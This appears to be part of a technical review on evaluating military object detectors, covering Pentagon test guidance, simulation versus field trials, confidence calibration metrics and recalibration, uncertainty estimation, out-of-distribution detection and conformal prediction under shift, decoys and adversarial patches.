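P is performance under attack divided by performance without it, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a normalised scale, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. If an attack halves a vehicle's average speed, P is 0.5. With T and C both at 0.2 and weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, R is 2.6. If the team then halves the time and cost, R rises by 12%, which exceeds the programme's 10% goal for the second experiment. But the attack does no more damage than before, so readers of any results will need to see P, T and C separately.

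Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that DARPA had awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract.

### Pentagon guidance and the people to apply it

*DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect in December 2024. Besides the independent test set, it calls for tests with deceptive inputs and poisoned training data, and for monitoring after a system enters service. It focuses on models trained from labelled examples, which include most detectors, and excludes generative AI. In 2025 the department added two guidebooks on testing during development, the *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*.

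While this guidance grew, the office that oversees independent operational testing shrank. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises a June report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, though it was back up to 45 by September. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some had finished testing or ended. The GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults but did not identify a case of this.

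Outsiders can also see less of the results. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. According to the *War on the Rocks* commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a board created in January 2026 can waive testing requirements not set by statute, which could presumably include parts of the manual.

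An October GAO report looked at ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, when lacking a monitoring plan is less serious than it would be for a system already in use.

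### Can simulated scenes replace field trials?

Unlike field trials, simulation lets a tester change the sun's angle while keeping everything else the same, repeat a scene thousands of times, and include situations too dangerous or rare to stage. Few programmes could afford 3,000 trials in each condition without it.

The Pentagon's manual is somewhat unclear about how far simulation can replace real data. It calls simulation a complement to live data and requires testers to check that a simulator represents the system and its surroundings accurately. But it also allows the independent test set to contain "real data, synthetic data, or both", so a program manager could cite it to justify a test set with no real images. Operational testers would still have to run the whole system, including its sensors and operators.

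Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues in *Sensing the Threat* that the military should field computer vision quickly and judge it under operational conditions instead of by abstract metrics. Operations expose a system to real weather and real opponents, but they are a poor source of miss rates because nobody knows how many hidden vehicles the detector missed. Pierson accepts that targeting requires validation across sensors, conditions and time, which is hard to obtain from operations alone.

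The evidence so far is against relying on simulation alone to test deception. RAND's patches worked in digital tests but largely failed in the desert, and how well one camouflage pattern worked on simulated vehicles depended heavily on the rendering program.

Testers can combine simulation and field trials by staging some of the same conditions in both. Suppose the simulator predicts a recall of 0.90 in the open and 0.45 under a net, and field trials give 0.88 and 0.70. Testers could then use the simulator to explore open scenes in more detail, but would need to correct it before using it for nets. Running more simulated trials would make the 0.45 more precise but no closer to 0.70.

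## Calibrated confidence and how it fails

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, give the exact condition, which must hold for every score s:

P(output is correct | score = s) = s

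A detector is overconfident when its scores are higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when they are lower. *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (2020) notes that calibration is a property of the classifier and the data together. A detector with calibrated scores on summer photographs may therefore be badly overconfident on winter ones, even though its weights are the same.

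Calibrated scores let a user set the threshold by weighing false alarms against misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) defines λ as the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being real, the expected loss is 1 − p for reporting it and λp for discarding it, so reporting has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/(1 + λ). The threshold is therefore 0.2 for an analyst who would accept four false alarms to avoid one miss, and 0.8 for a force that would accept four misses to avoid one false alarm. But if only a quarter of the boxes scored 0.9 are real, that force will act on reports it meant to exclude.

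### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Accuracy is the share of a detector's outputs that are right. A detector that always gives a score of 0.3 and is right 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated but not much use. A detector that always gives 0.7 and is right 95% of the time is accurate but underconfident.

Ranking is the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged but ruins calibration. That is why one attack in the ARMOR tests could cut the average score for cars to 0.14 while average precision stayed at 0.95.

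Confidence scores can be calibrated even if every report gets the same score, but they then can't be used to rank the reports. If 70 of 100 reports are right and all 100 have a score of 0.7, an analyst with time to check only 20 can't tell from the scores which to check first.

### Expected calibration error

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts detections into groups by score and finds the gap in each group between the average score and the share that are right. The ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

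ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in group b, N is the total number, a_b is the share of the group that are right, and c_b is its average score. Suppose a detector produces three groups of 100:

| Score | Detections | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 55 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 0.00 |

Each group contains a third of the detections, so the ECE is (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.00) / 3, or about 0.083. A user who sets a threshold of 0.8 would see only the first group, where the gap is 0.20. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which uses the MSTAR radar images, also measures the largest gap in any group, called the maximum calibration error.

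ECE depends on how the tester groups the detections and can be substantially biased, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns in a study of language models. If 50 of the detections with a score of 0.3 were right instead of 30, the three groups would give an ECE of 0.15. Putting all 300 detections in one group would give 0.017, because the high scores are too high, the low scores are too low, and the errors nearly cancel. Very small groups exaggerate the error. In a group of ten detections with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.5, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.12.

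A low ECE also does not show that confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. In one experiment in *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), an image-and-language model gave a stated confidence of about 0.9 for nearly every answer, and about 90% of its answers were right. The stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.011, but it scored a right answer above a wrong one just 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A score taken from inside the model had a worse ECE, 0.053, but scored the right answer higher 95% of the time.

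The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose half of a detector's reports are right. If it gives them all a score of 0.5, the Brier score is 0.25. If it divides them into two equal groups, one scored 0.9 with 90% right and the other scored 0.1 with 10% right, the Brier score falls to 0.09, while the ECE is zero in both cases.

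### Counting how well the box fits

D-ECE, the basic version of ECE for detectors, compares the confidence score with precision, so a box that barely meets the matching rule counts as much as a perfect one. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) criticised measures that ignore how well the box fits and introduced LaECE, a localisation-aware version.

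LaECE replaces the share of correct boxes with the average IoU of all boxes in the group, counting each false alarm as zero. If the correct boxes in the table have an average IoU of 0.8, the averages for the three groups are 0.56, 0.44 and 0.24. The gaps are 0.34, 0.16 and 0.06, and the LaECE is about 0.19, more than twice the D-ECE. *Beyond Classification* (2023) describes another definition, in which the score should equal the IoU itself. A user who receives a "calibrated" score of 0.8 therefore needs to know which definition the developer used.

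The choice matters most for tiny objects. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studied detecting people in thermal drone images, where the smallest people fill a box of about 4 by 12 pixels. Moving such a box two pixels sideways and one pixel up lowers its IoU with the correct box to 0.30, so it counts as a false alarm. The same shift leaves a box of 32 by 96 pixels with an IoU of 0.87.

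Zhang and Su used a measure based on pixel distance and judged 83.8% of the matched detections with an IoU below 0.5 to be correct. They also trained a detector to lower its scores on boxes that failed the IoU rule, but its calibration error (LaECE) increased. In the images where people stood out least, it rose from 0.069 to 0.076. The distance measure is better suited to searching for people, because a box that is two pixels off is just as useful to the searcher.

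### Misses have no score

Calibration over reported detections gives no information about misses, because an object without a box has no score. Suppose 100 lorries are in view and a detector reports ten boxes, each with a score of 0.9. If nine are right, its D-ECE is zero, but it has missed 91 lorries. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) makes a related criticism of measures that count only correct detections and false alarms, because they ignore everything the detector treated as background.

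Users can estimate how many real objects a detector's threshold discards if the scores are calibrated. If the detector discards 200 boxes with a calibrated score of 0.1, about 20 of them should contain real objects. This estimate leaves out objects that never received a candidate box, so Deshmukh and colleagues set separate requirements for calibration and for the share of objects that receive a candidate box.

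A driving experiment by Oksuz and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. They trained a detector on one collection of street scenes and tested it on another. According to figures Taylor, Picón and Dhakal cite, only 13.2% of its detections were wrong, but it missed 58.1% of the objects. Anyone who checked only the detections would have thought it fairly reliable.

### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

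Two common recalibration methods adjust a detector's scores without changing the detector. Both require labelled validation images that were not used in training.

Temperature scaling works on the logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities. If z_k is the logit for class k, the adjusted probability is

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum covers all classes. Logits of 3 for "lorry", 1 for "tank" and 0 for "background" give "lorry" a probability of 0.84 when T is 1 and 0.63 when T is 2. "Lorry" remains the most likely class at any temperature.

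To find T, a program runs the detector on the validation images and records the logits. It then searches for the T that minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the right answer. It divides the logits of every new image by that T.

If each box has a single score s, the program instead divides its logit, ln(s / (1 − s)), by T and converts the result back into a score. For the 300 detections in the table, the best T is about 2.1, which changes the scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.74, 0.55 and 0.40. The ECE falls from 0.083 to about 0.05, but the lowest score, which was correct before, is now too high. Platt scaling, a related method, adds a second number that shifts all the logits up or down.

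Isotonic regression is more flexible. The program sorts the validation detections by score and marks each as correct (1) or wrong (0). Wherever a lower-scoring group has a larger share of correct detections than the next group up, it merges the two and gives them their common average. It repeats this until the share never falls as the score rises. The program then replaces a new detection's score with the share for its group. In the example, 0.9 becomes 0.70, 0.6 becomes 0.55 and 0.3 stays the same, so the ECE on those images falls to zero. If 75 detections in the middle group had been correct, the program would have merged the top two groups and given both the same score, 0.725.

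*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) points out that both methods leave the predicted class unchanged. They also don't move bounding boxes or find missed objects.

Both methods assume that the validation images resemble those the detector will process in use. Suppose the validation images were taken in clear weather, and 70% of the detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Isotonic regression then changes that score to 0.70. In fog, perhaps only 40% of such detections are correct, but the calibrated score is still 0.70.

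### Driving experiments

Most experiments on the calibration of detectors under distribution shift come from driving. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested one detector that uses cameras and another that uses a laser scanner. They fitted each method of recalibration on ordinary street scenes, then tested it on other ordinary scenes and on versions with ten kinds of simulated corruption. The table gives the D-ECE in percent:

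| Recalibration | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted | Laser, ordinary | Laser, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| One temperature per class | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

In tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, corruption more than doubled the calibration error of detectors recalibrated with isotonic regression per class, but the error remained well below that of the unadjusted detectors. They write that the recalibrated detectors were nearly as badly calibrated as the originals under corruption, which is true of the camera detector with a single temperature but not of isotonic regression. Recalibration on ordinary images can therefore still help after a shift, though much less than a test on ordinary images would suggest.

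Recalibration can also correct a detector's confidence scores without preventing a loss of accuracy. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues tested detectors on street scenes with simulated fog. According to Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, isotonic regression lowered the LaECE, a measure of calibration error, from 18.5% to 10.0%, but fog still made the boxes less accurate. In tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues on ordinary scenes, recalibration did not change the camera detector's mean average precision (mAP) of 38.3%. If only 40% of reports are right in fog, recalibration can at best give them a score of 0.4, so the user knows not to rely on them but still lacks reliable reports.

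Taylor, Picón and Dhakal adjusted the threshold instead. They chose a threshold on clear daytime images so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects, but at night it missed 28% to 36%. Thresholds chosen on labelled night images brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Because this method starts from labelled objects, it counts misses, which ECE does not. It also requires labelled images from each condition and a way to identify the current condition.

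### Do overhead and radar studies agree?

Studies of overhead images also find overconfidence under shift, but the largest one tested how well networks classify whole scenes, not how well they detect vehicles. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared 16 networks on four sets of overhead images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Average accuracy was 0.84 on clear images, 0.34 under the third of five levels of cloud and 0.15 under the heaviest. Confidence fell much less. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04 on clear images, but under the heaviest cloud ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across the networks. Motion blur did much less damage than cloud.

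Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clear images from each set, could not counteract this. The networks were already well calibrated on clear images, so there was probably little for the temperature to correct. This may also explain why recalibration looked more useful in the driving tests, where the detectors started out poorly calibrated.

The networks' calibration ranking on clear images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud, so a developer could not have avoided the problem by choosing the network that was best calibrated on clear images. Under cloud, networks pretrained on overhead images became more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. On the two sets where every network received the same colour images, the overhead group's average ECE was 0.44 under the third level of cloud, compared with 0.25 for the other group, although the two were practically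 equal on clear images. Passing low-confidence images to an analyst would still have missed many wrong answers, because the networks gave them high confidence.

Other work on overhead images has found similar results. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) combined photographs with SAR images to map land cover, and found that rival methods were overconfident in cloudy areas, while its own stayed close to calibrated. In Zhang and Su's thermal images, training that kept people with their original backgrounds raised the LaECE by 0.023 where people stood out least, without lowering mAP. A background shortcut may therefore make a detector's confidence scores less reliable even when mAP doesn't fall.

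There is less evidence for radar. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that when clutter changes, confidence can stop tracking the error rate, so average confidence may overstate accuracy. Shaya did not report confidence scores for the experiment with an incomplete radar library. Neither study gives the calibration error of a SAR detector before and after a change of angle or scene.

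Models are often overconfident when conditions shift, but not always. *Bigger or Cheaper?* set a threshold so that a model would answer 90% of questions about clear images, then kept it for degraded ones. The larger of two models answered only 39% of questions in low light and 44% in glare, and all of those answers were right. The smaller one answered 65% in glare, and 82% of those answers were right. These were image-and-language models, so the result may not apply to detectors.

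Developers also rarely report calibration figures. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on general-purpose models for overhead and other Earth-observation data, and none included a calibration measure.

### The US Air Force missile test

The Air Force missile recogniser described earlier was overconfident when it failed on near-vertical views from a new sensor. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said that its confidence was 90% but that it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The news site Defense One reported this in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* summarised in December 2021.

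According to the article, the software's false confidence worried Simpson more than its low accuracy, but Simpson still did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. The article also cites Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, who calls algorithms "brittle" when they can't adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions.

If every output had a score of 0.9 and a quarter were right, the ECE would be 0.65. But the article doesn't name the model or the sensors, or give the number of images. It also doesn't explain whether 90% was an average score, whether "right" accounted for misses, or how accurate and confident the program was before the change.

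The gap between the program's accuracy and its 90% confidence is probably real despite the missing sample size, if 90% was the average score. Even if the program had been right in just one of four independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would reach only 81%. The gap can't be used to estimate how overconfident other military systems are.

Temperature scaling could not have corrected a single yes-or-no score of 0.9 to 0.25, because raising the temperature cannot lower such a score below 0.5. Isotonic regression could have, but only with labelled near-vertical images of missiles. The recogniser would still have been wrong three times out of four, so those images would probably have been more useful for training it.

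## What a confidence score reveals about the cause of an error

When a calibrated detector gives scores of 0.8, 80% of those outputs are right. Because that figure is an average over many outputs, the chance that a particular box labelled "tank" with a score of 0.8 contains a tank can be higher or lower than 80%, even if the image resembles the ones on which the developers measured calibration. For the Air Force's missile recogniser, even the average would have been unreliable, because the new images did not resemble the old ones.

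### A calibrated score that fits neither group

Suppose a detector gives 750 detections a score of 0.8, some in clear light and some in shadow:

| Light | Detections | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| Shadow | 250 | 125 | 50% |
| Both | 750 | 600 | 80% |

The score is calibrated over all 750 images but wrong for both the 500 in clear light and the 250 in shadow. A lorry in shadow closely resembles the second group, so its detection has only a 50% chance of being right. The analyst's argument holds only if the image is like a random draw from all 750, and an analyst who can see the shadow knows that it isn't. If 250 detections were in clear light and 500 in shadow, overall accuracy would fall from 80% to 65%, even though the detector would work as well as before in each kind of light.

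Rescaling the score cannot separate the two groups. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression use only the score, so they give every detection that scored 0.8 the same new value. Telling the groups apart requires other information, such as the brightness of the ground around the vehicle.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a medical example, in which a calibrated risk of 0.6 covers one subgroup where everyone has cancer and another where 20% do. They call the resulting error the grouping loss, and divide the expected Brier score (the average squared gap between score and result) into three parts:

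Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

For the 750 detections, the calibration loss is zero. The grouping loss is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and 80%, or (2/3) × 0.15² + (1/3) × 0.30² = 0.045. The remaining 0.115 is irreducible only if light alone affects the chance of an error. If distance matters too, some of that remainder is also grouping loss.

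Nobody knows the true chance of an error for a single image, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a minimum for the grouping loss. They take images with similar confidence scores, divide them by features computed inside the network, and compare accuracy between the parts. They tested 15 networks trained on ordinary photographs. Most had substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys and other unusual renderings of the same subjects, and recalibration did not reduce it. The researchers found little or none on ordinary photographs. A developer who looks for hidden subgroups only in familiar images may therefore miss the ones that matter in use. The networks classified whole images and did not locate objects within them, so the size of the effect in military detectors remains unknown.

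### When an opponent chooses the cases

Accuracy at a given score is Σ w_g a_g, where w_g is the share of detections in group g and a_g is the accuracy in that group. Calibration matches the score to this sum for one set of shares, but an opponent can change the shares. If the opponent's crews always park in shadow, accuracy at a score of 0.8 falls to 50%. Crews can learn to park there just by noticing which vehicles survive.

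An opponent can also add a kind of object that the calibration images did not contain. In the earlier example of tanks mixed with decoys, each extra decoy lowers the share of correct reports, while the scores stay the same.

### Do different causes produce different scores?

If each cause produced its own pattern of scores, an analyst could work back from the score to the cause. The evidence gives little support for this:

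| Cause | Pattern one might expect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deep shadow | A low score or no box | Mixed. Detectors found nobody in simulated near-darkness, but scene classifiers stayed confident under heavy cloud |
| Clutter | Middling scores for objects that resemble the target | Weak. When radar clutter changes, confidence can stop tracking the error rate |
| Unfamiliar view | A lower score | Contrary in the Air Force test, where confidence stayed at 90% |
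| Decoy | A score as high as the real vehicle's | Plausible, but published accounts give no measured scores |
| Patch | A low score for a vehicle in plain view | True of some patches. One cut average scores from 0.96 to 0.14, but one of RAND's mainly added false alarms |

The same confidence score can have different causes. A score of 0.4 could come from shade, a camouflage net, distance or an adversarial patch, and a score of 0.9 could come from a real tank, a decoy or an object misidentified from an unfamiliar angle.

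Even if a pattern in the scores occurs more often with one cause, it is weak evidence for that cause unless the analyst knows how common each cause is. Suppose 30% of shaded lorries and 60% of patched ones score between 0.3 and 0.5. If 90 lorries are shaded and 10 are patched, 27 of the 33 in that range are shaded, so shade is the better guess. If the opponent patches 50 of the 100 and the rest are shaded, 30 of the 45 in that range are patched, so a patch is the better guess.

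### Poor images and lack of knowledge

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. A lorry so distant that it covers six pixels may look exactly like a bus, and training on more such images will not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's training. A detector may be uncertain about a sharp photograph of a vehicle absent from its training set, but could learn to recognise the vehicle from more examples. Knowing which kind it faces would help a force decide whether to send a better sensor or collect more training images.

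A common way to estimate the two is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, give the standard formula, which in words is

entropy of the average answer = average entropy of the answers + disagreement

Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, a measure of how evenly an answer spreads its probability over the classes. The average entropy serves as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Here is how it should work with two networks and two classes, lorry and bus:

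| Image | "Lorry", network 1 | "Lorry", network 2 | Average | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant lorry | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Unknown vehicle | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |

The average score is 0.5 in both rows, so the formula would add the information that the score lacks. In practice, however, the two estimates mostly rise and fall together. Mucsányi and colleagues tested 12 methods that allow this division on a large set of photographs, and the rank correlation between the estimates was at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they used a related formula to estimate that this unavoidable correlation is no more than 0.45.

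Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain one way the division between epistemic uncertainty and noise goes wrong. If all the networks make the same mistake, they agree, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is low. The mistake is counted as noise instead, because the noise estimate equals the true noise variance plus the squared error of the prediction. With a true noise variance of 0.01 and a shared error of 0.5, the noise estimate would be 0.26. In their simulation, a group of networks failed to learn a complicated curve, and the resulting errors were counted as noise although the data contained almost none. Networks that have all learned the same background shortcut could go wrong in the same way, agreeing confidently on a wrong answer.

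Other tests support the criticism. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that two common methods failed to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) found that the aleatoric estimate was unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, though groups of networks separated the two kinds better than the other methods tested.

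*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty on photographs of faces. It measured how often a corrupted image gets a higher uncertainty than a clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. The epistemic estimate, which is meant to detect unfamiliar images, averaged 0.599, barely above the aleatoric estimate's 0.587. When something covered part of the face, the epistemic estimate did worse than an ordinary confidence score by 0.042. It may also do poorly on vehicles under nets, although faces are a poor substitute for vehicles.

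Uncertainty estimates can still warn of errors without explaining them. *Ev-YOLO* (2026) describes a detector that estimates the uncertainty of each edge of a box. The detector was trained on ordinary driving scenes, and its estimates separated wrong detections from right ones better on unfamiliar scenes, including some in severe weather, than on familiar ones. High uncertainty is a reason for an analyst to be careful with the box, but fog, a camouflage net or a new vehicle might each produce it.

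*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) sets three requirements for cleanly separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The two estimates should be almost uncorrelated, the aleatoric estimate should track unavoidable error, and the epistemic estimate should rise on unfamiliar inputs when image quality stays the same. A method that met all three would still put an unfamiliar angle and a printed patch in the same category. It would also give a good decoy low uncertainty of both kinds, because the image is clear and the networks agree.

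### Calibration within known conditions

The obvious remedy for the mixed group is to calibrate each condition separately, giving shaded detections a score of 0.5 and the others 0.95. As with separate thresholds for day and night, developers need labelled images from every condition and a way to identify the current one. The more conditions they separate, the fewer images they have to calibrate each one.

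Taylor, Picón and Dhakal also tested separate thresholds on real traffic images in fog, rain, sand and snow. With the same 20% limit as in their night tests, these thresholds kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4% in all four conditions, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all conditions, the detector missed 25.1% in fog. However, their programs for estimating the weather from the camera image could not reliably identify fog.

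A second model from the same study needs no weather label. It estimates how likely each box is to be real from 68 measurements, including the box's confidence score, size and overlap with stronger boxes. On driving images from the same collection as its training images, its calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. On a separate set of fog images, 17% of the boxes it rated about 9.1% likely to be real were real. The additional information about each box therefore improved calibration in familiar conditions but did not guarantee good calibration in new ones.

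Calibrating confidence scores separately for each condition offers little protection against deception. A decoy in the shade is assigned the accuracy of the "shade" group, but that accuracy was measured on cases that did not include such decoys. This kind of calibration works best with conditions that the opponent cannot alter. The time, the sun's position and the sensor's depression angle come from flight records, so an opponent can exploit them but cannot easily falsify them by changing the scene.

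### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach checks whether an image resembles the training data. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on SAR images for the US Navy and Air Force in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. Their networks turn each image into a list of 256 numbers before naming a vehicle. A program measures the distance from a new image's list to the nearest list in a reference set of images similar to the training images. It flags the new image as unfamiliar if this distance is greater than 99% of the distances between the reference images and their own nearest neighbours.

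They trained 50 networks on simulated images with heavy added noise and examined four closely. The table gives the range across the four:

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar depression angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, about 30 degrees | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The program flagged the clean simulated images as unfamiliar more often than the real ones, but the networks classified the simulated images more accurately. At 30 degrees, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, though this test had only 114 images of two vehicle types. Rainey and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity is not a good substitute for measuring accuracy.

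Within one set of images, a flag gives some indication of which ones a network has misidentified. On real images at similar angles, the four networks were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on flagged images than on the rest. A flag is therefore a reason to look again, but the share of flagged images is a poor estimate of how badly a system is performing.

Some programs are designed to detect vehicles outside the library. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) trained networks to recognise ten vehicle types in radar images and to respond weakly to three others, then tested the networks on vehicles absent from training. The program rejects a vehicle if the magnitude of the network's internal response (the square root of the sum of its squared values) falls below a limit.

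A single network trained only on simulated images scored an unknown vehicle as more likely to be unknown than a known vehicle 82% of the time. Adding 250 real images to the training set raised this to 91%, and averaging 25 such networks raised it to 95%. Those 25 networks identified the ten known types correctly 92% of the time when the test included only known vehicles and gave no option to label a vehicle unknown. When the test included unknown vehicles and that option, overall accuracy was 74%, largely because the networks mistook many unknown vehicles for two of the known types.

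Familiarity can also be used to correct a confidence score. Beemelmanns and colleagues added a measure of how closely each object resembled correct detections from training. On corrupted driving scenes, this lowered the calibration error of their best camera detector from 7.4% to 7.2%. When they trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%.

Small changes are the hardest to detect. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) compared methods of telling corrupted pictures from clean ones. On a measure where guessing scores 50 if half the pictures are corrupted, plain confidence scored 56 for the mildest corruption and 75 for the most severe. The best method scored 80 for the most severe corruption.

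A good decoy looks familiar, so it can pass a check for unfamiliar objects. A patch is more likely to trigger the check, but an attacker with a copy of the software could compute a patch that lowers both the detection score and the unfamiliarity measure. An opponent could also add unusual but harmless features to many vehicles so that the software flags nearly everything.

### Conformal prediction

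Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, such as "lorry or tank", that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The user runs the network on, for example, 99 labelled images it has not trained on and computes 1 − p for each, where p is the probability the network gave to the right class. For a target rate of 90%, the 90th smallest of these values is Q. The set for a new image includes every class with a probability of at least 1 − Q. If Q is 0.7, that threshold is 0.3, so probabilities of 0.50 for lorry, 0.35 for tank and 0.15 for bus give the set "lorry or tank".

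The procedure works because the new image's value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, however bad the network is. This requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Images from a new season or sensor, or images arranged by an opponent, break this condition.

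The guarantee also applies only on average across all images. If twice as many images were taken in clear light as in shadow, the sets could contain the right class for 98% of the clear images and 74% of the shadowed ones and still meet the 90% target. Conformal prediction therefore has the same problem with mixed groups as calibration, unless developers apply it to each group separately.

For a detector, the same idea can limit misses. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal choose the highest threshold for which

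nR/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration images, R is the average share of objects missed in them, and α is the limit. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, R must be no more than 19.2%. The detector never boxed 11% to 18% of the objects at any score they considered, so no threshold could guarantee a miss rate below that.

Deliberate attacks undermine the guarantee directly. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that imperceptible changes to an image can drastically reduce how often the set contains the right class. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an attacker can also leave the right class in the set but add many others. If the set lists every vehicle type, it always contains the right one but doesn't help identify the vehicle.

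Qian and Xing also attacked the calibration images, so that they would resemble the attacked images in use. The stronger the attack during calibration, the more often the prediction sets later contained the right class. With a 90% target and a tolerance of two percentage points, the sets met the target over a range of attack strengths. The defender still has to guess roughly how strong the attack will be. By their formula, the width of the acceptable range is proportional to the tolerance and shrinks as the network becomes more sensitive to small changes.

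*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) calculates how far the guarantee that a prediction set contains the right class can fall for each strength of attack. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025), earlier robust methods either produce larger sets or fail against other kinds and sizes of attack. Guarantees against a small change to every pixel don't cover a printed patch, which changes a few pixels a great deal. They also don't help with decoys if the list of classes has no entry for "decoy", because then no set can contain the right answer.

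### Passing uncertain cases to an analyst

A system can also abstain when it is uncertain and leave the decision to a person. If it passed all 250 shaded detections in the mixed group to an analyst, 95% of the other 500 would be right. A rule based on the score alone could not pick out the shaded detections, because all 750 have the same score.

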